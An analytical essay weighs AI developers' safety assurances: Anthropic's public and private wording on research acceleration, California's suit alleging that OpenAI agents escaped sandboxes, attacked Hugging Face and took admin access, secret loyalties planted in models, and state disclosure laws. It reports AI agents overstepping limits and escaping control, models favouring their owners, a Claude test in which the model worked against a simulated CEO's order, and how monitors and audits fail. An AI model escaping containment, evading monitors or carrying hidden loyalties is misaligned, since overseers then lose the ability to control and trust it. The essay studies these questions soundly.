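### Anthropic's reasons and its November filing

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both of METR's November documents. Its redactions to the assessment covering October removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

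Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. A company that fears the pace of AI has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, not to speed up its rivals. But because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

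Anthropic doesn't redact everything it can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. However, they worked only from the internal report, so they saw much less that a competitor could use.

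In early November, Cotra noted that Anthropic was telling investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| 14 August | Public risk report | "Not yet" |
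| Early November | Share filing | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | July models plausibly past the threshold |
| 10 November | Amended share filing | Threshold met |

Anthropic wrote in the amended filing that it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with the August statement, because Anthropic could truthfully say in August that it hadn't observed a doubling and in November that it expected one. But the threshold already covered expectations in July, when Anthropic's estimate was just below 2 and better models were on the way, so it presumably expected to pass 2 soon. Anthropic may have a good answer, such as evidence from models it built after July, but it would probably have redacted that evidence.

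### Rounding, caution, secrecy or understatement

In the August wording, Anthropic used 2 as an exact cut-off for a quantity it could measure only roughly. Rounding can't explain the wording, because 1.97 rounds to 2.

Caution is a better explanation. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it must have put the chance that it had passed 2 below 50%. "Not yet" was its best guess. The statement wasn't a lie on Marsili's definition, which requires the speaker to think the statement more likely false than true. But Anthropic expressed less doubt in public than it had. If it thought there was, say, a 40% chance that it had crossed a line, it shouldn't have told people flatly that it hadn't. It also matters what a company is cautious about. A scientist who fears overclaiming will wait for better evidence before announcing a doubling, but someone in charge of an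 early warning should report that it may have gone off.

Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for the redactions than for this sentence. Disclosing "roughly two" would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic let METR publish a similar figure in November. Perhaps the figure was more sensitive in August, when rivals who saw it might have put more effort into automating their own research. Even so, Anthropic could have kept the number secret and still written that it might have crossed its threshold.

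The remaining possibility is that Anthropic deliberately understated its progress. Its motive for doing so is less clear than it looks. Declaring that it had crossed a safety threshold could have alarmed regulators a few months before it sold shares, but rapid progress also attracts investors.

An earlier error had also been reassuring. METR found that Anthropic, in its February risk report, had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as negative, which presumably made its model look less able to automate research. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Two reassuring errors are very weak evidence of bias, since both would be reassuring a quarter of the time if errors were equally likely to go either way.

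Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that this happened midway through METR's work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Outsiders can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

But the August report contained worse news than a doubling of research speed. It disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't cover contractors' chats, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed a powerful internal model that it didn't plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to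 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic had volunteered a lot of alarming information, provided that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern, which he would be unlikely to do if the company were trying to hide that acceleration.

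Outsiders know the private wording because Anthropic showed it to METR and then let it become public, although the company had the right to redact it. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic two days before the risk report came out, so Anthropic had reason to expect that someone would compare the private and public wording.

Suppose someone started with a 20% suspicion that Anthropic meant to understate its progress. They might think that a company with that intention is twice as likely as an honest one to publish a more reassuring version than its private one. They might also think that an honest company is three times as likely to let an evaluator reveal the difference. In odds, that gives

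1/4 × 2 × 1/3 = 1/6

or about 14%, slightly less than they started with. The two ratios are guesses, but someone who counted only the difference in wording would have reached 33%.

On this evidence, the August sentence was mildly misleading because it left out a doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private about its own threshold. Excessive caution explains the omission better than a plan to deceive does. Motivated reasoning may also have played a part, since people find it easier to be cautious about a number when a higher one would be inconvenient.

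The delay may have mattered more than the wording. Brinsa argues that when models help build their successors, oversight would have to happen before the public hears of an advance. Nearly 12 weeks passed between the risk report and METR's review. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about five and a half months.

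### California's allegations against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but hasn't yet had to prove them, and no court has ruled on them.

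According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had suitable safeguards at every stage of development. The state says OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in sandboxes, closed computing environments secure enough to stop the models from breaking out and doing damage. OpenAI also allegedly described its experiments as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. These are the state's summaries, and a court will need the original words because the exact wording matters. "We monitor our models" could be true even if a company's monitors missed something, but a promise of constant oversight is much harder to defend if a model escaped for days without anyone noticing.

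In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. The state says hundreds of agents took part in a coordinated attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI accepts that it lost control, and says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The dispute is therefore about what OpenAI knew before the attack.

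The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions, but deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It further accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

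Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state describes unauthorised access to or attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It alleges that in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

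Finally, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

### OpenAI's account and its disclosures

OpenAI says that Hugging Face alerted it to the attack. If that is true, OpenAI didn't hide an attack that it was watching, but it also means that its monitoring had failed to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another company.

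OpenAI has since slowed down, even though this put it at some disadvantage. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In September it disclosed another incident, in which a research model had gained limited internet access. In response, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November.

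In the same document, OpenAI describes its new precautions. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

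OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it was shelved because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A company that cared only about sales could have released the model and kept the test results to itself. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks of sales rather than the whole product.

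OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, look for weaknesses. They spent three weeks inside the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents, as it stood up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. METR has also published a brief investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved, reasoned and worked together. The vulnerabilities are independent evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than "robust" suggests, but they don't show whether the people who called it robust knew about them.

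### Whether OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI made all of these disclosures and took all of these precautions after the attack, when it had strong reasons to look responsible. They are much better evidence of what kind of company it was in the autumn than of whether it believed its assurances in the spring. Tightening its containment after the escape doesn't prove that it knowingly misled the public either, because it may have learned about the problem from the escape.

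Much of the deception case therefore depends on whether OpenAI "ignored" the earlier signs or "missed" them. If executives saw reports that agents were escaping and kept telling the public that the sandboxes were secure, there was a gap between what they knew and what they said, like the one that counted against the tobacco companies. If nobody noticed the signs, the assurances were wrong but sincere, and the failure was one of competence. An intermediate possibility is that an engineer saw the signs but the people who wrote the public statements never heard about them.

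In judging OpenAI's honesty, the dates of the more than 80 losses of control matter more than the total. If most of them happened before July and OpenAI knew about them then, it is hard to see how it could have honestly promised secure testing. If OpenAI found most of them by searching its old records after the attack, they are weak evidence of what it believed earlier. It also matters what OpenAI counted, because an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a government database could each count as one loss of control.

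The state warns that the known attacks may be only a small part of the total. The number still undiscovered depends on how good OpenAI is at finding them. If it finds nine in ten, about nine more are undiscovered beyond the 80 it has admitted to, and if it finds only half, another 80 are.

Not all of OpenAI's alleged conduct points to deception. Testers have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards, since they want to know the worst it could do, though this makes secure containment more important. The state says that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta uses this to argue that the attack was foreseeable, but it also means that OpenAI wasn't denying the danger, and the alleged deception concerns its safeguards. The state quotes current as well as former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term",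 so OpenAI evidently hasn't silenced all its staff.

The claim of obstruction is worrying, but companies that expect a lawsuit often give investigators as little as they can, whether or not they have something to hide. Details of how agents broke into other people's systems could also help attackers. OpenAI could answer both concerns by giving the attorney general a complete list of incidents in confidence. Refusing to do even that would be more suspicious than the redactions.

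California could win its suit without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. One of the two grounds is the state's unfair competition law, which requires the state to show only that a business practice was likely to deceive the public. The other, public nuisance, doesn't require deception at all. A judgment against OpenAI would therefore not prove that it lied, unless the court also made findings about who knew what. If OpenAI settles without admitting liability, as DuPont did over C8, the public may never learn whether it lied.

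### The documents that would settle each case

Anthropic's critics have both versions of the disputed statement, which outsiders rarely get, but they don't have the history of the edit. Anthropic wrote in one version that it was plausible the company had exceeded a factor of 2, and left this out of the public version. A comment in the draft such as "this tells competitors too much" would support the company's stated concern for secrecy, whereas "this would mean we've crossed the threshold" would be evidence of deliberate understatement. The redacted data might show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but not why it left the statement out. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees, but a subpoena limited to METR's full findings would not cover the drafts.

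OpenAI's critics know more about what happened and less about what the company believed. Outsiders can establish that its agents attacked Hugging Face, that its monitoring had weaknesses at the time and that it changed its methods afterwards. To work out what OpenAI knew when it gave its public assurances, they need a dated list of every incident it had detected before the attack, including who received each report. If an executive read in June that agents were escaping and then approved a statement that testing was secure, the state would have strong evidence of deception. If the first report to reach any executive came from Hugging Face, OpenAI misled the public because it was itself mistaken about its safeguards.

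## Assurances about secret loyalties

Unlike OpenAI's accidental loss of control over its agents, a secret loyalty is a danger someone creates on purpose, and that person may help run the company that assures the public its models are safe.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

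Secret loyalties differ in how widely they are active ("activation breadth") and in how freely the model chooses its actions ("action space breadth"). Suppose a restaurant owner secretly pays a hotel concierge. If the concierge's loyalty is narrow in both respects, he names the owner's restaurant whenever a guest asks for seafood and is otherwise honest. If it is broad in both, he treats every conversation as a chance to help the owner and works out each time what would help most, such as praising the restaurant, passing on gossip about a rival or befriending a food critic.

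The two scales can also vary independently. A concierge who slips the same leaflet into every guest's bill is always active but always acts in the same way. Another might behave normally until a rival restaurateur checks in, and then do whatever suits the situation.

A narrowly loyal AI model might recommend one firm's product when asked one kind of question. A broadly loyal model that wrote software, did research and advised officials could look for ways to strengthen one politician in all of this work, and its secret loyalty could contribute to a seizure of power. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider broad loyalty the most severe long-term threat. They thought models at the time weren't yet capable of it but might be soon.

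A developer can also make a model loyal openly, for example by writing in its model spec (a document that sets out how the model should behave) that it should favour the company's products. Customers can then go elsewhere and regulators can object. Kwon and colleagues think such pressure may be enough to deal with open loyalties, but it can't work on a loyalty that nobody knows about.

Models can favour someone without anyone having planned it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories in 5,757 trials. The models advised a fictional company on investments that would cost money at first and pay off later. Their recommendations leaned towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to favour the executive. The bias presumably benefits whoever holds the job, so a new chief executive would gain as much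 from it as the old one.

A model may also develop misaligned goals of its own during training, such as avoiding shutdown. Unlike a secret loyalty, these goals don't serve another person or group, and a developer that fails to mention them may not know about them.

### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this by asking the model whether people should colonise Mars.

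In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the Grok model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and replied "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long answer with a table of both sides' arguments.

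Grok's standing instructions didn't mention Musk, and told it to find sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model checked Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company also changed the instructions to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself.

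Kwon and colleagues cite a case like this as a reason to take the threat seriously, but it is a doubtful example of a secret loyalty. There is no evidence that anyone intended it. Looking up a person's opinion also isn't the same as advancing that person's interests, although repeating an owner's politics to millions of people might advance them. The behaviour was barely secret either, since Grok displayed its searches on the screen, and anyone who planted a loyalty on purpose would probably have hidden it better.

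It isn't proven that this was an accident either. That explanation came from xAI, which had an interest in people believing it, and outsiders haven't seen the training data. The new instruction may also have stopped the searches without removing the tendency behind them. Still, an accident is much more likely, so finding that a model is biased towards its owner wouldn't prove that the owner intended it.

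### Why this changes the problem of trust

A developer may honestly be unsure about the chance of a catastrophe. But a person who has ordered a secret loyalty knows what they tried to do, even if they are unsure how well it worked, so they can't honestly deny having tried.

A developer's own leaders could be behind a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives as hard to constrain. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne cite frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as precedents, although none involved turning an AI model to personal use.

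Few people might need to know about a secret loyalty, so nearly everyone at the company could sincerely deny it. AI agents now do much of the work of building new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that agents write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that people at frontier developers review less than 0.01% of what their internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors do examine what staff don't read, and the paper's main concern is misaligned agents. But an executive who once needed a team of engineers to build in a secret loyalty might now need only a few accomplices, or none.

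This makes leaks less likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

If three people know, it is about 14%. The tobacco companies needed large research departments to learn what they knew, and former scientists eventually testified, but someone who plants a secret loyalty doesn't need researchers to discover it.

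### Three people who give the same denial

Suppose an executive has secretly ordered that a new model be loyal to them. A journalist asks three people at the company whether the model has a secret loyalty: the executive, a spokesperson who doesn't know about the order, and a safety lead whose team has tested the model and found nothing. Each replies, "Our model has no secret loyalty."

The executive is lying. The spokesperson is sincere but wrong, like the press officers who called a risk "very low" because nobody had told them otherwise. The safety lead is also sincere and has some evidence, but not enough to make the statement without qualification.

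A journalist starts with a 2% suspicion that a model has a secret loyalty, and can't tell whether the person denying it knows the truth. An executive would deny it whether guilty or innocent, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the suspicion stays at 2%. A spokesperson who knows nothing would also deny it in either case, so that denial doesn't change the suspicion either.

The safety lead's denial is worth something. Suppose the tests would catch 40% of secret loyalties and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would have a secret loyalty. The tests would catch eight of those, and the other 12 would pass along with the 980 clean models. The probability that a model which passes has a secret loyalty is therefore

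12 / (12 + 980) ≈ 1.2%

Reassurance from the only person with evidence has reduced the journalist's suspicion by less than half. If the spokesperson then adds, "Our safety team has checked," the suspicion stays at 1.2%, because this repeats the same evidence.

The safety lead could have said, "We found nothing, and our tests catch about 40% of the loyalties we plant in practice models." This would be more honest, and it would let the journalist do the calculation. But the 40% would be uncertain. If the team had planted ten loyalties and found four, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and a clean result would leave a suspicion of between 0.5% and 1.8%. A real culprit with authority over the tests might also be harder to catch than a colleague running an exercise. If that halved the detection rate to 20%, the suspicion would fall only to 1.6%.

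The executive's denial would be stronger evidence if lying carried a greater risk. Suppose 30% of guilty executives would refuse to deny a secret loyalty under oath, while all innocent ones would agree. A sworn denial would then lower the probability of guilt from 2% to about 1.4%. A refusal would be much stronger evidence, unless lawyers routinely advised innocent executives to refuse.

### Whether secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment

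In May 2026 some researchers argued that secret loyalties are an easier problem than misalignment. The central reason, according to Kwon and colleagues, is that a secret loyalty has a specific principal, so testers can draw up a list of suspects, whereas a misaligned model could have almost any goal. About 25 people might be worth checking first, mostly company leaders and senior officials of powerful states. Including every insider with access to training would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000.

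The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude raised the alarm about a new model that appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to stop, but Claude helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing. This is some evidence that Claude doesn't simply defer to Amodei, but the experiment covered only one situation and didn't test loyalty to anyone else.

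Long lists also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of the people it checks, it will flag about 20 out of 2,000 even if the model is loyal to none of them. The company would then have to investigate those people, most or all of them innocent, and the real principal might not be on the list.

A second reason for optimism is that someone has to plant a secret loyalty, whereas misalignment emerges in training without anyone asking for it. That person would probably use an AI research system and would have to instruct it in fairly ordinary language, so a company that keeps its staff's messages to such systems can search them for those instructions. This safeguard depends on someone keeping and reading the messages, and an executive may decide who does.

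Defenders might also learn what to look for by planting loyalties in practice models and studying the results. Even supporters of the argument claim only that this might work, and it depends on the practice models resembling those a real culprit would make.

Unlike a training process, people can also be deterred by the threat of punishment. A researcher caught planting a loyalty could lose their career and face prosecution, and wouldn't get a chance to try again. The threat is weaker against a foreign intelligence service, and may not work at all on a chief executive who hopes to become too powerful to prosecute. Investigators would also need to show that someone planted the loyalty deliberately, and who it was, since the Grok case suggests a model can come to favour its owner by accident.

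Someone who compromises one company's model has probably not compromised the others, so models from different companies could check one another. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of them if every company failed to solve the same technical problem. Cross-checking works less well if one state infiltrates several companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that other companies' models can't judge its model's work.

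The argument underrates how much harder it can be to detect a planted loyalty than misalignment that training produces by accident. Someone who plants a loyalty wants it to stay hidden and may know how the company looks for it. Most of the defences also rely on the company to police itself. The argument is therefore fairly convincing about outsiders and junior staff, but much less convincing about the people who run the company.

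Present methods may be unable to detect secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained them into openly available models, and that tests which only question a model from the outside failed to reveal them. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests inadequate and describe every defence they examined as significantly underdeveloped. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying of its own tests that it expects deliberately planted, narrow bad behaviours to be "especially difficult to catch". This admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, because a developer has little to gain from making it.

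### Which signs of deception fail

A gap between what a company says publicly and what its staff believe privately is normally one of the best signs of deception, but with secret loyalties it may not appear in any document. Investigators could read every memo the safety team wrote and find that its members believed what the company published. Only a handful of people would know the public statement was false, and they would have strong reason to write nothing down.

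Comparing what a company tells different audiences doesn't help either, because the company would give everyone the same denial whether or not it was guilty. Outsiders also can't look for errors that all lean the same way, since "our model has no secret loyalty" is a single claim, not a series of forecasts. The company won't have unfavourable results to withhold unless its tests find something, and it doesn't need to silence staff who know nothing.

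The motive also differs, because someone who plants a secret loyalty may want power more than sales. Evidence about what the company would earn is therefore irrelevant.

How leaders treat checks on themselves is still informative. If every change to a model's training needs two people's approval, a chief executive who demands an exemption may simply be impatient, but one who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would have a stronger reason to insist. Closing an investigation soon after it finds something odd would be even more suspicious.

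Dropping a check that has found nothing is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan from February 2026 to examine a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training. The company was looking for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, its published account of how the model should behave. In October Anthropic retired the goal and stopped running the check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later re-run found nothing either.

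Anthropic's decision to end the check is very weak evidence of anything improper. A guilty company might want to end such a check, but an innocent one might also drop a check that finds nothing, and Anthropic announced its decision and gave its reason. The check was also limited to problems that Claude itself could detect. But routine checks can deter people even when they find nothing, so ending one removes a small reason to trust later assurances.

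### Disclosures that would carry weight

Since denials are worth so little, outsiders should ask for disclosures that a guilty company would find hard to make.

One assurance is a complete record of how the company trained the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where the data came from, what anyone changed and who approved each model for use, and storing the record where nobody can alter it unnoticed. They also want more than one person to approve important changes, which would make it harder for an executive to act alone, provided the rule applied to executives. However, saving every step of training would take an enormous amount of storage, and auditors may not be able to repeat a training run exactly to check the record.

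Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This could reveal that someone had swapped the model after training, but not that someone had planted a loyalty during training, because the loyalty would already be in the approved weights. Announcing these systems doesn't prove much by itself. The records would be far more convincing if outsiders could examine them and no executive could edit them or switch off the record-keeping.

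An outside audit would be stronger evidence than the safety lead's clean result if the auditors could question the model and also examine its training data and internal workings. They should also publish how many of the loyalties planted in practice models they found, and how often they raised false alarms. If their methods caught 90% of loyalties instead of 40%, a clean result would lower a 2% suspicion of a secret loyalty to about 0.2%. The auditors would have to report to someone other than the executives they were investigating.

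Cross-checks depend least on the developer's honesty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and have its staff use them to check one another's work. If each model independently had a 2% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that all three had one would be

0.02^3 = 0.000008

or 1 in 125,000. But if there were a 0.5% chance that a single state had compromised all three, that alone would be 1 in 200, about 600 times as likely. The benefit therefore depends mainly on whether the companies' staff, data and security are really separate.

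Disagreement between the models would only be a reason to investigate, since they also disagree for innocent reasons. Agreement can also mislead, because *Loyalty Capture* found a bias towards the boss in models from different laboratories. A government official who asked three models to check one another might get three answers that all favoured the official's superior.

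## Laws and outside access that test company statements

A company's denial of a secret loyalty or any other danger is weak evidence if the company faces no penalty when the denial is false. Laws can penalise false denials, and some US states have begun to do this. Evaluators with access to a company's records can check whether a denial is true, and a few AI developers now allow some of this checking.

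### What California's law forbids

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

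Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than the million that Saeri and colleagues used, but a leader who used a secretly loyal model to take power gradually might never cause fifty deaths in a single incident. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a developer could mislead people about a dangerous model trained with less computing power without breaking this law.

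Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both bans cover exaggeration as well as reassurance, but neither applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

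The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A chief executive who avoids asking for the safety team's estimate and then calls the risk "very low" may be sincere, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. SB 53 therefore gives executives less reason to stay ignorant than a law that banned only statements the speaker knew were false. The press officers who had never heard of the safety team's 10% estimate are a harder case, because the statute doesn't specify whose good faith counts.

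Anthropic's August statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research would probably survive a legal challenge. The state would have to argue that the statement misled people about something important, even though it may well have been true. Anthropic could answer that its best guess was a speedup of less than 2x and that it had reasons for caution.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to the large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about a millionth of the value of a company worth close to $1 trillion. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit by investors who read the state's findings.

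The disclosure duties may matter more than the fines. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the published and full versions, as METR did at Anthropic.

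### A dispute over one model release

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as "high". The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

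OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it thought this model couldn't do. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The two sides disagreed more about what OpenAI had promised than about how dangerous the model was. A company that writes its own framework can benefit from any vagueness in it. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if it had written down the narrower reading before testing the model than if it first offered that reading after seeing the results.

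Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. If that is right, a ban on false statements will rarely catch anyone until companies have to make more specific claims.

When California sued OpenAI in November, it didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53. That makes sense because the unfair competition law it used instead lacks SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

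### Other states, customers and investors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Older laws protect customers and investors.

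| Law | What it forbids or reveals | What the accuser must prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk; reveals frameworks and incidents | The statement was misleading on an important point and falls outside the good-faith exception | Vague claims, smaller models and gradual seizures of power |
| RAISE Act | False statements by large developers; reveals frameworks and incidents | A false statement or a missing report | Much the same as SB 53 |
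| Illinois SB 315 | Reveals problems that auditors find | Nothing, since the audits happen without an accusation | Problems that arise and disappear between audits |
| Consumer protection law | Business practices likely to deceive customers | Reasonable customers would probably be misled about something important | Statements with little connection to a product |
| Securities law | Misleading statements to investors | The point was important to investors, and in many cases the company knew or was reckless | Harm to anyone except investors |

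Consumer protection law applies far more readily to a claim such as "we monitor our models constantly", which could persuade a business to buy, than to an executive's essay about human extinction. Customers who sue under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, and most people exposed to a catastrophic risk haven't yet lost either because of it.

Securities law is better suited to statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-sale document isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how the opinion was formed. "We believe the risk is very low" implies that somebody at the company has looked into the risk, so a company that had done no serious work on it could be liable even if its directors believed the statement.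 Investors who sue over such a document don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that warning investors that a problem "could" happen may be misleading if it already has. A filing that said Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety threshold would therefore have been legally risky if the company knew it had already met the threshold.

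But investors can recover only what they lost on their shares. If a misleading statement about biological weapons never affected the share price, securities law would offer nothing to the people the statement endangered.

### Free speech and disputed science

The First Amendment limits how far a US state can punish these statements. As Henricksen explains, courts presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to exclude lies as a whole from constitutional protection. Lies lose that protection when they cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation do.

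There is a good reason to protect even confident statements about catastrophic risk. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 99%. An official who could fine a company for calling the danger negligible could also fine one for calling it grave. Governments also have an interest in what the public believes, particularly if they want to promote or control an AI industry.

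When a developer describes how an unreleased model behaved in a private test, hardly anyone outside the company can contradict it. Courts usually say that the remedy for false speech is true speech, but that remedy works poorly here because it requires someone who knows the truth and is free to tell it.

Henricksen objects that the law has its priorities backwards because it punishes cheating one customer but often protects deceiving the whole public. Henricksen counts millions of deaths from tobacco, opioids, lead and sugar among the harms of such deception, and argues that courts should consider these harms when deciding what speech to protect. Henricksen accepts that any new rule would have to be narrow and that people must remain free to be wrong.

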